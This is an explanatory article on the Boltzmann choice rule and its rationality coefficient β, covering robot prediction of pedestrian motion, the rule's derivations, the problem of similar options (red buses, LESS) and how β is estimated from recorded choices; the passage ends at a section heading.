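# Modelling human rationality with a temperature parameter in confidence-aware prediction

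## The choice rule and its rationality coefficient

A robot that moves among people needs to predict where they will walk so that it can stay clear of them. One common way is to assume that a person wants to get somewhere and is more likely to take a route the better it is. The Boltzmann choice rule expresses this assumption as a formula with one adjustable number, the rationality coefficient β, which sets how strongly the person favours better options. In confidence-aware prediction, a robotics technique, the robot estimates β while watching someone and treats a low estimate as a sign that its model of that person is failing.

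Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, worked with a small quadcopter that has to cross a room while a person walks through it at about one metre per second. Suppose the software knows where the person is heading. The simplest forecast is a straight line to that spot. This forecast assigns zero probability to the person being anywhere off the line, so the quadcopter may fly right beside the line and have no warning if the person steps around a coffee spill. If the forecast instead treats every direction as equally likely at every moment, then within a few seconds it spreads the probability over much of the room and leaves the quadcopter few paths that count as safe.

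Data on real pedestrians count against both forecasts. *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities* (Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) analysed 552,478 walks by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco. The routes were efficient but consistently longer than the shortest available route, and the relative gap grew with distance up to about a kilometre. People do better on very short trips. *Effect of the Street Environment on Walking Behavior* studied 219 walks in the Chinese city of Dalian, averaging 356 metres, and found that 66% followed the shortest route exactly. A perfect-optimiser model would still get the other third wrong, even though there were often few routes to choose from.

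The idea that people fall short of perfect optimisation without being random is much older than robotics. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon objected, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, that the standard theory requires more information and computation than any organism has. Someone selling a house, in Simon's example, might treat any price above $15,000 as satisfactory without working out the best price obtainable. Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry it now covers a wide range of theories that depart from perfect rationality. The Boltzmann rule is one of these theories, but it omits the shortcuts Simon wanted to describe and represents only how often people's choices miss the best option, and by how much.

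### The rule, with three routes

Suppose a person faces several options, and the model assigns each option a utility, a number for how good its outcome is for that person. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, the probability that the person picks option a is

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b))

U(a) is the utility of option a. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, so the numerator is a positive weight that grows steeply with utility. The denominator sums these weights over every available option b, including a itself, which makes the probabilities add up to one. β multiplies each utility before the exponential and can be zero or any positive number. The formula is also called softmax, logit or noisily rational choice. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) calls it the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the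 branch of machine learning in which software learns to act from rewards.

Take a person with three routes home. Route A is worth 4, route B is worth 5 and route C is worth 1. At β = 1 the weights are about 54.6 for A, 148.4 for B and 2.7 for C. They add up to 205.7, and B's share of that is 72%. Other values of β give quite different people:

| β | Route A (utility 4) | Route B (utility 5) | Route C (utility 1) |
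|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 47% | 17% |
| 1 | 27% | 72% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | about 2 in a billion |

At β = 0 every weight equals one, so utility has no influence. As β grows without limit, the probability of B approaches one. As β increases from zero, the probability of A, the second-best route, first rises from 33% to 36% and then falls. This is because raising β shifts probability from options that are worse than the person's current average to better ones, and A beats that average only at low β.

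No value of β can make A more likely than B. The best option is always the most likely or tied for most likely, a limit that the Stanford AI Lab stressed in a blog post on robots that work with risk-averse people. A's probability never rises above about 36% at any β, so if most people take route A, the rule cannot match them unless someone changes the utilities.

The probabilities depend only on differences in utility. Dividing one probability by another cancels the denominator, so the odds of B against A are exp(β × (5 − 4)), or about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1. Adding 100 to all three utilities leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is convenient for modelling walking, where the natural utility is minus the distance still to cover.

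The Boltzmann rule also makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. Taking A instead of B loses one unit of utility, while taking C loses four. At β = 1, the person takes A about 20 times as often as C. A simpler rule, known in reinforcement learning as ε-greedy, lacks this property. Under it, the person chooses the best option most of the time and, at some fixed rate, picks uniformly at random from the whole list. If we set that rate so that B again gets 72%, A and C get 14% each, which makes route C more than ten times as likely as under the Boltzmann rule.

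The two rules also respond differently when the routes' values change. Suppose roadworks cut the value of B from 5 to 4.01, barely above A's. The fixed-rate rule still gives B 72%. The Boltzmann rule at β = 1 gives A and B about 49% each, which seems much closer to how people would treat two nearly equal routes. A robot using the Boltzmann rule therefore assigns substantial probability to small detours from the best path and very little to large ones.

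### From one choice to a whole walk

A person walking makes a series of choices, and the value of each step depends on what follows it. Models of walking therefore apply the choice rule to Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total utility the person can expect from taking it now and acting well afterwards.

Fisac and colleagues assume that the person wants to reach a known goal by the most direct path, so the Q-value of a step is minus the sum of the step's length and the straight-line distance left to the goal. If someone ten metres from a door takes a one-metre step towards it, nine metres remain and the Q-value is −10. A step to the side leaves slightly more than ten metres, so its Q-value is −11.05, and a step backwards leaves eleven, so its Q-value is −12. If the person can only go forwards, backwards, left or right, β = 1 gives a probability of 54% for forwards, 19% for each side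 and 7% for backwards. Fisac and colleagues also ran two comparison robots with β fixed at 0.05 and at 10. In this example, β = 0.05 makes the four directions almost equally likely, at between 24% and 26% each, while β = 10 gives the step towards the door a probability of more than 99.9%.

Someone who stands still travels no distance and remains ten metres from the door, which gives −10. A step towards the door gives the same value, because the formula penalises distance but not time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, avoided this in a similar model of movement through mazes by penalising the agent as much for staying put as for a step along the grid. Decisions like this are built into the utilities before β is applied, and they affect which actions count as mistakes under the rule.

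Randomness can enter a walk in two ways. In the examples so far it enters at each action: the person makes a fresh random choice at every step, using the Q-values of the steps on offer. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the rule once, to whole trajectories. A trajectory is the entire sequence of places and actions from start to finish, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. (There is no separate β in their formula, because the scale of the learned rewards does the same job.)

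The two versions can give different probabilities even when the utilities are the same. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths between two points. One path branches off at the start, while the other two share a first stretch and split later. With noise over trajectories, each path has a probability of one third. With noise at each action, the person is equally likely to take either branch at each fork, so the lone path gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the return trip, the forks come in a different order and these probabilities change. If one of the two paths that share a stretch is slightly better than the lone path, the lone path is still almost twice as likely as the better one, so the best path may not be the most likely.

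The same thing happens with the three routes home. Suppose A and B begin along the same street, C turns off at once, and β is 0.25. Noise over trajectories gives A, B and C the same probabilities as before: 36%, 47% and 17%. With noise at each action, the first choice is between a street whose best continuation is worth 5 and a turning worth 1, and the shared street gets 73%. Splitting that 73% between A and B gives 32% for A and 41% for B, leaving 27% for C. Route C gains ten percentage points, even though its value hasn't changed, because the action-level rule counts only the best continuation of the shared street, while the trajectory-level rule counts both routes that begin there.

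Ziebart and colleagues compared the two versions on real driving. They recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles, and learned the drivers' preferences among road types, speeds, lanes and turns from a fifth of the usable trips. They then predicted routes for the remaining 7,403 trips, given the start and end of each. The trajectory model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance actually driven, against 77.3% for the action-level model and 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. The two versions differed more in the probabilities they assigned. The average log probability of the drivers' real routes was −6.85 under the trajectory model and −7.91 under the action-level model. If these are natural logarithms, the trajectory model typically gave the true route almost three times the probability. This difference is more relevant to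 a robot that plans around a spread of possible paths, because it needs good probabilities more than a single best guess. Still, the robot model of Fisac and colleagues uses the action-level form.

### Temperature, and the units of β

Papers use "temperature" in opposite ways. The formula comes from physics, where temperature divides the energy and a hot system is a disordered one. Under that convention, the temperature is 1/β, and a high temperature means erratic choice. The person with β = 0.25 has a temperature of 4, and the person with β = 5 has a temperature of 0.2. Pitis follows this convention and calls β the inverse temperature. The Stanford AI Lab post instead calls the multiplier itself the "temperature parameter", so an infinite temperature makes the person perfectly rational. The meaning of β also varies between papers. Pitis mentions a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, on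 learning from human preferences, that uses β for the coefficient Pitis writes as 1/β. The only reliable check is whether the number multiplies or divides the utility.

A value of β also means nothing without the units of utility. Multiplying the utilities of the three routes by ten, to 40, 50 and 10, and dividing β by ten leaves every probability unchanged. Observed choices determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, and Pitis concludes that any claim about the right temperature is vacuous until someone fixes that scale. Fisac and colleagues used a β of 10 for their confident robot, with distances measured in metres. In centimetres, the same robot would have a β of 0.1. Comparing values of β from two papers therefore tells us very little about which people behaved more rationally.

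### Where the rule came from

The rule reached robotics by way of psychology and economics. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce published *Individual Choice Behavior*, which proposed an axiom about how people choose. One consequence, as Decision Science News explains, is a ratio rule: each option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. Setting the strength of an option to exp(β × utility) gives the Boltzmann rule. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden developed the same formula, under the name of conditional logit, into a statistical method for estimating what people value from what they choose. (Luce and McFadden started from different assumptions, and both derivations limit where the rule can be expected to hold.)

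Cognitive scientists then used the rule in reverse, treating observed actions as evidence about utilities. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used this approach to infer an agent's goal from its movements. Their 2009 paper tested the approach, called inverse planning, against human judgement. Sixteen participants watched dots move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals each dot was heading for. The model that best matched their ratings had β = 2.0 and allowed the dot to change its goal along the way. Because the researchers fitted this β to observers' ratings, it measures how rational observers expect others to be, which may differ from how rational those others actually are.

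Ziebart and colleagues brought the rule into inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of recovering a reward function from demonstrated behaviour, with their 2008 taxi study. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) applied the same method to people on foot, so that a robot could reach its goal quickly without getting in their way. In 2018, Fisac and colleagues interpreted β differently in their quadcopter work.

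### A trait of the person, or confidence in the model

On the older reading, β is a property of the person. Baker and colleagues call it the agent's "level of determinism", and the usual name, rationality coefficient, suggests the same. Someone with a high β pursues goals efficiently, and someone with a low β is careless or distracted. If that is right, it makes sense to measure a person's β once and reuse it later.

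A difficulty with this reading is already visible in the 2009 paper. Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who is walking down the street, pauses, turns round and runs the other way. Their simplest model assumes that she has one fixed goal, so it can explain her movements only with a low β, meaning that she pursues the goal noisily. Their other models allow her to change her mind or run an errand first, and the same movements can then look quite sensible at a higher β. Only the list of goals available to the model has changed, so at least part of the low β must have come from the model.

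Fisac and colleagues mainly interpret β as model confidence, a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's current motion. When someone detours around a spill that the robot has not detected, the motion looks irrational under the model even though the person is acting rationally. The low β then reflects a gap in the robot's map. On this interpretation, there is no reason to expect β to stay constant for one person, or even during one walk. It may be high while the person heads for the door and drop at the edge of the spill.

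The formula is the same under both readings, and watching someone walk will not always show which one is correct. A clumsy person in an empty room and a careful person avoiding a puddle the robot can't see can take the same path. This may not matter much for the next second or two of collision avoidance, since in both cases the robot should widen its forecast and keep more distance. It matters a good deal for what the robot should remember afterwards, because a low β is worth keeping for that person's next visit only if it was caused by the person rather than the puddle.

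## Why the rule is exponential, and how it treats similar options

Many formulas make better options more likely. For example, someone choosing among the three routes home could pick each route with probability proportional to its utility, which gives 40% for A, 50% for B and 10% for C. The Boltzmann rule is popular partly because researchers have derived it from different starting points, including how the odds between options should behave, noisy judgement, and the effort of thinking. β means something slightly different in each derivation. They all lead to a formula that treats every option as entirely separate from the others, which is a poor description of paths across a room because most of them closely resemble some other path.

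### Odds that multiply

Luce's axiom is now usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. It requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. If someone is three times as likely to take route B as route A, this must still be true when route C is closed.

Pitis points out that the fixed-rate rule, ε-greedy, fails this test. With the error rate that gave B 72% and the other two routes 14% each, the odds of B against A are about 5.1 to 1. Closing route C leaves two routes to share the random picks, so B gets 79% and A gets 21%, and the odds fall to 3.8 to 1. The Boltzmann rule at β = 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in both cases.

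IIA alone does not make the rule exponential in measured utility. According to *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit*, IIA and the assumption that every option has some chance of being chosen give the logit form only for an unknown utility function, which may be a curved function of the measured utility. Choosing in proportion to utility also satisfies IIA, since the odds of B against A are 5 to 4 with or without C. But under that rule, adding 100 to all three utilities makes the routes almost equally likely. This is a serious defect when the zero point of utility is arbitrary, and the rule makes no sense when utility is minus a distance.

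The missing assumption is that the odds depend only on the difference between two utilities. Write ψ(d) for the odds of an option against another that is d units worse. Route B is one unit better than A, and A is three units better than C. Multiplying the odds of B against A by the odds of A against C gives the odds of B against C, so ψ(1) × ψ(3) must equal ψ(4). The same argument works for any three options:

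ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

When utility differences add, the odds must multiply. If better options are always more likely, ψ must be increasing, and the only increasing functions that satisfy this rule are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(β × d) with β above zero. At β = 1, the three odds in the example are 2.7, 20.1 and 54.6, and the first two multiply to give the third, up to rounding. In this derivation β is a growth rate, because each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds by exp(β).

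The argument needs at least three options. With only two, there is no chain of odds to multiply, and any increasing function of the difference works, provided the two probabilities add up to one. Data on pairs of options, however many, therefore cannot justify the exponential through this argument.

### The best option after noise

The second line of work began with the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. In his theory, each option produces a momentary impression equal to its true value plus random noise, and the person picks the option with the highest impression. Thurstone tentatively assumed that the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). For choices between two options, this gives almost the same predictions as Luce's axiom.

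To get exactly the same predictions, we need noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that the noise falls below x is exp(−exp(−β × x)). Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, shows how the formula follows. Route B wins if its impression beats the better of the impressions made by A and C. The larger of two independent Gumbel variables with the same spread is another Gumbel variable with that spread, centred on

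(1/β) × log(exp(β × U(A)) + exp(β × U(C)))

(The logarithms are natural.) At β = 1 this is 4.05, so B, at 5, now faces a single rival at 4.05. The difference between two Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, so B wins with probability exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(4.05)), or 72%, as under the Boltzmann rule.

The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, in units of utility, so a larger β means less noise. The quadcopter study used distances in metres and fixed β at 10 for its confident comparison robot, which amounts to assuming that people misjudge each step by about 13 centimetres. For the robot with β = 0.05, the assumed error is about 26 metres.

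Other noise distributions generally break IIA. In one of Pitis's examples, option A looks worth 2 or 5, option B looks worth 0 or 4, each with equal probability, and option C always looks worth 3. A person choosing between A and B picks A three times as often as B. When C is added, they pick A only twice as often as B. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across options, only the Gumbel distribution satisfies Luce's axiom for choices among three options. For choices between two, other distributions also satisfy it.

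Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, say that there is no clear economic or psychological reason known for human error to follow this particular curve. Yellott offers an indirect reason. Suppose a person can choose coffee, tea or milk, and then someone sets out ten identical cups of each. The chance of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. Within Thurstone's theory, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for any number of copies. The best of ten Gumbel impressions is, on average, higher than a single one by log(10)/β, and this increase cancels because it is the same for all three drinks. It would not cancel with ten coffees, one tea and one milk.

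In transport research, the noise often represents factors the analyst left out of the utilities, such as comfort or fares, rather than randomness in the person's decisions. A low β may then mean only that the analyst has measured too little, which fits reading β as model confidence better than reading it as a trait of the person.

### Entropy and the price of information

The rule also appears as the solution to an optimisation problem. Suppose the person chooses a whole set of probabilities q, one for each option, to maximise

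Σ q(a) × U(a) + (1/β) × H(q)

The first term is the average utility. The second contains the entropy H(q) = −Σ q(a) × log q(a), a measure of unpredictability that is zero when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely. At the best q, moving a little probability from one option to another gains nothing, so U(a) − (1/β) × log q(a) is the same for every option. This makes q(a) proportional to exp(β × U(a)).

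For the three routes at β = 1, always taking B scores 5, because its utility is 5 and its entropy is zero. Choosing uniformly at random scores 3.33 + 1.10 = 4.43. The Boltzmann probabilities score 4.68 + 0.64 = 5.33, and no other probabilities do better. In this version, 1/β is the weight on entropy.

It may seem odd that anyone would want to be unpredictable. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give a more natural account, in which predictability takes effort. An antelope that worked out the best of all possible escape routes would be eaten before it finished. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, that costs add up over successive steps, and that reaching a less probable result costs more. These assumptions force the cost to be −(1/β) × log p,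 where p is that probability. The decision-maker starts with habitual choice probabilities p₀ and pays for every departure from them. The best trade-off between utility and this cost is

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) × exp(β × U(a))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If all the habits are equally strong, this is the ordinary rule, and 1/β is the price of processing information. Otherwise, a β of zero gives habitual behaviour, not uniformly random behaviour.

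This means the best option is no longer always the most likely one. For example, a person might take route C 80% of the time out of habit, and A and B 10% each. At β = 0.25, that person still takes C, the worst route, 62% of the time and B, the best, only 21%. At β = 1, B rises to 66% and C drops to 10%. But using the rule this way requires knowing the person's habits.

Matějka and McKay reach a similar formula for a person who doesn't yet know what the options are worth. The person can investigate before choosing, in whatever way seems most useful, but loses λ of payoff for each unit by which the investigation reduces uncertainty, measured as entropy. This is like asking yes-or-no questions that each reduce the payoff by a fixed amount. Under the best strategy, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(v/λ) times a weight for that option, where v is its true payoff. So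 β is 1/λ, and choices are more accurate when λ is smaller. The weights reflect what the person believed before investigating. If the person had no way of telling the options apart beforehand, the weights are equal and the plain Boltzmann rule holds.

This version also gives a reason to expect β to vary between situations. If λ is fixed, the person gathers more information when more is at stake. If the person's capacity for information is fixed instead, as in some related models, the effective λ depends on the choice, so a β measured in one setting may not apply in another.

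The exponential form depends on measuring information by entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for one given set of prior beliefs, models that measure the effort of gathering information differently can reproduce any model in which people add noise to utilities and pick the option with the highest total. The assumption that attention takes effort therefore gives little reason by itself to prefer the Boltzmann rule to its rivals.

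### Choices that follow one another

A walk involves many choices in a row, and in that setting the entropy term conflicts with expected utility theory, which values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. A lottery that sent someone along the three routes with the Boltzmann probabilities for β = 1 would be worth 4.68. The entropy formula values the choice at 5.33, although the person takes each route with the same probability as in the lottery.

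Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. Weighted averages apply to what the environment imposes, while the extra 0.64 is an option premium, the value of being able to choose. Four groups of axioms express this idea:

- Preferences over fixed plans, where only the environment is random, follow expected utility theory.
- Preferences stay consistent over time, so that what the person prefers after a step matches what they preferred for that stage beforehand.
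- IIA holds twice. Under Policy IIA, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their Q-values. Under Value IIA, the probability of an action depends only on how much value the person would lose if that action disappeared.
- Better actions are more likely, and improving an action never lowers the value of having the choice.

Pitis proved that, with at least three actions and a future that counts for less than the present, these axioms hold exactly when the agent follows the Boltzmann rule for some positive β and values its future choices by the soft Bellman equation. (One further assumption extends the ordinary averaging over chance events to future points of choice.) The ordinary Bellman equation, a basic tool of reinforcement learning, sets the value of a situation equal to the Q-value of its best action. The soft version replaces this maximum with a smoother quantity:

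V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s, and the sum runs over the available actions a. R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, E averages over what the environment may do, and γ discounts future value. As β grows, V(s) approaches the value of the best action, so the equation approaches the ordinary one.

In the example of the three routes home, A and B share their first street. With β at 0.25, valuing that street by its best continuation gave route C a probability of 27%, whereas applying the rule to whole routes gave 17%. The soft value of the shared street is 7.30, and weighing this against C's value of 1 also gives C 17%. When each turn has a deterministic outcome, as here, the soft Bellman equation makes step-by-step choices agree exactly with a single choice among whole trajectories. But 7.30 is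 a strange value for a street that leads to nothing worth more than 5. At a low β the premium for having two routes is large, and it would be larger still if both were worth 5, even if they differed only in which pavement they followed.

The proof relies heavily on value IIA. At β = 1, losing route B would lower the value of the choice from 5.33 to 4.05, a loss of 1.28, and B's probability of 72% equals 1 − exp(−1.28). To show that probability and loss must be related in this way, Pitis builds up a set of options one at a time. Adding B and then C must give the same total value as adding C and then B. Given the exponential odds, only this relation meets this requirement for all probabilities, and summing the losses gives the soft Bellman value.

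Someone could accept all of the theorem's claims about choice probabilities and still value a choice at its plain average, 4.68, but Value IIA rules this out. Under plain averaging, removing one of two equally good routes doesn't change the value of the choice, and nor does removing one of ten, even though the person had a 50% chance of choosing the removed route in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption and gives two replacements for it, but both are equivalent to it given the other axioms, so they don't add independent support. The theorem also assumes that choice has value of its own.

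Luce wanted to describe human choice, but Pitis offers the axioms as guidance on how an artificial agent should choose. A robot designer who wants to predict people can use them to see what to check before applying the rule, but whether pedestrians satisfy them remains an open question. The axioms also don't fix the value of β, so it has to come from data.

### Red buses and blue buses

Pitis takes the agreement among so many derivations as evidence that the rule is structurally important. That seems fair as a remark about mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about people, because each derivation relies on something that nobody observes directly, such as the shape of the noise or the effort needed to acquire information. IIA is easier to check, and it fails in ordinary cases.

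The economist Gerard Debreu raised the problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and later versions of it use buses. In *Nested logit*, Bierlaire describes a commuter who can drive or take the bus. Both take the same time, and travel time is the only factor in the model, so each has a probability of 1/2. The bus company then paints half its buses red and the other half blue. If the model lists these as separate options, it has three options of equal utility and gives each a probability of 1/3. The car's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the total for buses rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though travel times haven't changed.

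Changing β doesn't help, because the rule always gives three equally good options a probability of 1/3 each. The problem is that the rule assumes the noise in each option is independent. A commuter who dislikes the red bus because of its fares or crowding will dislike the blue one for the same reasons, so the two errors should be correlated. Pitis gives a similar example in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The rule gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the one distinct reply 9%.

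The usual repair is nested logit, which groups similar options into nests. The commuter first chooses between car and bus, and then, having settled on the bus, between red and blue. Each stage follows the Boltzmann rule with its own coefficient. The value of the bus nest at the first stage is the same logarithm of summed exponentials as in the soft Bellman equation, here U + log(2)/β₂, where U is the utility shared by all the options and β₂ is the coefficient within the nest. With β₁ as the coefficient for the choice between nests,

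P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^(β₁/β₂))

If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the car gets 1/3 as before. As β₂ grows relative to β₁, the model increasingly treats the buses as one option, and the car's share rises back towards 1/2. When β₁ is half of β₂, the car gets 41%.

Researchers can estimate the ratio from data. Bierlaire fitted both models to 2,544 choices among non-stop flights, one-stop flights with a single airline and one-stop flights with several airlines. With the two one-stop options in a nest, the estimated ratio was 0.53, which implies a correlation of about 0.72 between the unmeasured parts of their utilities. The test statistic for the nested model against plain logit was 35.4, above the threshold of 3.84 for rejecting plain logit.

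Hausman and Wise (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the IIA property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed another repair, a model that lets the noise on different options be correlated. In Matějka and McKay's model, the person ignores a duplicate if they know beforehand that the two buses are equally good. This doesn't contradict the model's derivation of the Boltzmann rule, which assumes that the person can't tell the options apart beforehand. Someone who knows that the two buses match, but not how either compares with the car, can already tell the car from the buses.

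### Paths that resemble one another

Nests work when someone can list the options and sort them into groups. But a person crossing a room can follow any of infinitely many paths, most of which differ from their neighbours by a few centimetres, and these paths don't divide naturally into groups.

The problem arises even in a model with only a few actions. For someone ten metres from a door who can step in four directions, β = 1 gave the step towards the door a probability of 54%. If the programmer adds a second, nearly identical step towards the door, the robot assigns the two steps a combined probability of 71%, even though the person and the room haven't changed.

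Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a version of the rule for continuous trajectories. The name stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides the usual weight of a trajectory by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / D(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, R(ξ) is its reward, and D(ξ) adds up its similarity to every available trajectory. Like the trajectory model in the taxi study, the formula has no separate β. Similarity depends on features such as the length of a path or its distance from an obstacle, and it decreases along a bell curve as the features of two trajectories become more different. The curve's width determines how different they can be and still count as similar, and the method picks the width that best fits a sample of trajectories. If three identical paths pass an obstacle on the right and an equally good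 one passes it on the left, each path on the right has a density of three. The three together count as one path, so the left path still has a 50% probability, compared with 25% under the Boltzmann rule.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on 77 people recruited online, after excluding three who failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short paths around it, and 47.5% of them chose the left one. A second group, of 37 people, saw the same grid with two more paths on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, a statistically significant difference from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

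This is decent evidence against the plain rule, but only modest evidence for LESS. With 37 people, a result of 41% is compatible with a true share from about 25% to 56%, so the extra paths may well have drawn some people to the right. Participants also tended to favour one of the three paths on the right, which neither model predicted. Choosing a drawn path on a screen is also quite different from walking across a room.

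The same crowding affects what a robot learns from watching people. The Boltzmann rule gives a demonstrated path a low probability when it has many good neighbours, so the robot learns too little from demonstrations in crowded regions and too much from those in sparse ones. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations each from LESS and the Boltzmann rule, each model recovered the true preferences better than the other when it had generated the demonstrations itself. Which model is better for learning from real people therefore depends on which is closer to how they behave.

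Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. In separate tasks, the participants had to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. A robot cannot sum over every possible motion of such an arm, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of trajectories, and an unlucky sample may distort what it learns. The researchers drew ten samples of each size, from 10 trajectories to 1,000, and measured how much the ten estimates of a person's preferences varied. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent estimates with samples of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories, and the two methods were indistinguishable at 300 and 1,000. The trend was similar in the table task. In the task with the participant's own body, the methods differed only at 1,000.

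When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations for a task, the result reversed, and the Boltzmann rule was more consistent than LESS. They suggest that a few of the 12 demonstrations are likely to fall in sparse regions, where they dominate the Boltzmann estimate and keep it stable from sample to sample. The experiment measured only consistency because the participants' true preferences were unknown, so a stable estimate could still be wrong. Bobu and colleagues leave open whether the Boltzmann rule is preferable when a robot has many varied demonstrations.

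## Fitting the coefficient to recorded choices

None of the derivations of the Boltzmann rule gives a value for β, so we have to estimate it from people's choices. If we know the utilities, this is an easy statistical problem with at most one answer. If we don't, the same choices don't determine β, and without further assumptions we can't even infer from them what the person wants.

### Matching the average

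The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the β that makes the recorded choices most probable. Take someone who makes n independent choices, a₁ to aₙ, from the same list of options. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single choices, and its logarithm is

L(β) = β × (U(a₁) + … + U(aₙ)) − n × log Σ exp(β × U(b))

To find the peak, we differentiate with respect to β. The first term gives the total utility of the recorded choices. The derivative of the logarithm is Σ U(b) × exp(β × U(b)) / Σ exp(β × U(b)), which is the average utility the rule predicts at that β. If Ū is the observed average and E(β) the predicted one,

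slope of L = n × (Ū − E(β))

The slope is zero at the peak, so the best β makes the predicted average equal the observed average. Differentiating once more gives

curvature of L = −n × Var(β)

where Var(β) is the variance of utility under the rule's probabilities. This variance is positive unless all the options are equally good, so L always bends downwards and has one peak at most.

Suppose the person with three routes home, worth 4 (A), 5 (B) and 1 (C), takes B seven times, A twice and C once. The average utility of these choices is (35 + 8 + 1) / 10 = 4.4. The rule predicts an average of 3.33 at β = 0, 3.95 at β = 0.25 and 4.68 at β = 1, so the β that matches 4.4 lies between 0.25 and 1. Trying values in that range gives about 0.55.

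The standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of n × Var(β). At β = 0.55 the variance is 1.02, so the standard error is about 0.31. A 95% interval based on the likelihood is asymmetric, running from about 0.05 to 1.35. Ten choices are enough to make purely random behaviour look unlikely, since the record is about 12 times more probable at β = 0.55 than at β = 0, but they give little idea of how consistent the person is. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 100 choices. If the true β were 5, it would take about 15,000, because a person who almost always picks B makes very few mistakes to measure.

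Large mistakes strongly affect the estimate of β. If the one trip along C had been along B, the average would be 4.8 and the estimate would be 1.45. A single odd trip, perhaps to post a letter, therefore lowers the estimate by more than half.

The estimate also depends only on the average score of the recorded choices. Someone who takes A six times and B four times also averages 4.4, so the fit gives the same β of 0.55 and the same likelihood. But this person takes A, the second-best route, most often, while the fitted rule predicts B 59% of the time and A only 34%. A fitted β is therefore no evidence that the rule describes the person. Checking that requires comparing the predicted share of each route with the observed share.

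The same method works for whole trajectories if each has a fixed total reward. It gets harder when the value of a step depends on noisy choices later on, as in the soft Bellman equation, because changing β then changes the Q-values too. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace maximum likelihood from McFadden's single choices to sequences of choices, where the computer has to solve the person's planning problem again for each candidate set of parameters. (They write σ for 1/β and use β for the discount factor, which is γ here.)

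### A perfect record

Someone who takes route B ten times out of ten has an average of 5, and no finite β makes the rule predict that average. The slope of L stays positive however large β becomes, so the estimate grows without bound. An infinite β would mean that the person never makes a mistake, and ten trips are far too few to establish that. An average below 3.33 would give a negative β, but if we allow only values of zero or more, the estimate is zero.

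A prior, a probability distribution for β chosen before looking at the data, keeps the estimate from growing without limit. A simple prior has density exp(−β), which has a mean of 1 and makes larger values less likely. This prior subtracts β from L and 1 from the slope, so the peak is now where n × (Ū − E(β)) = 1. For ten choices of B, the predicted average E(β) must be 4.9, which gives a β of 2.2.

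But this estimate depends heavily on the prior. A prior of the same shape with a mean of 10 gives 4.6. For the mixed record of seven, two and one, the two priors give 0.47 and 0.54, so the choice between them hardly matters.

With only two options, there is a formula for the estimate. If one option is better by d and the person picks it k times out of n,

β = (1/d) × log(k / (n − k))

with a standard error of (1/d) × √(n / (k × (n − k))). If route C is closed and the person takes B seven times and A three times, β is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.69. That is less precise than the estimate from ten choices among three routes, because a clearly bad option reveals more about a person's consistency than a slightly worse one. The formula also reproduces the observed share exactly, whatever it is (apart from 0% and 100%, and negative values of β if the person usually picks the worse option).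 A record of one repeated choice between two options therefore cannot test the rule at all.

### One person's coefficient or everyone's

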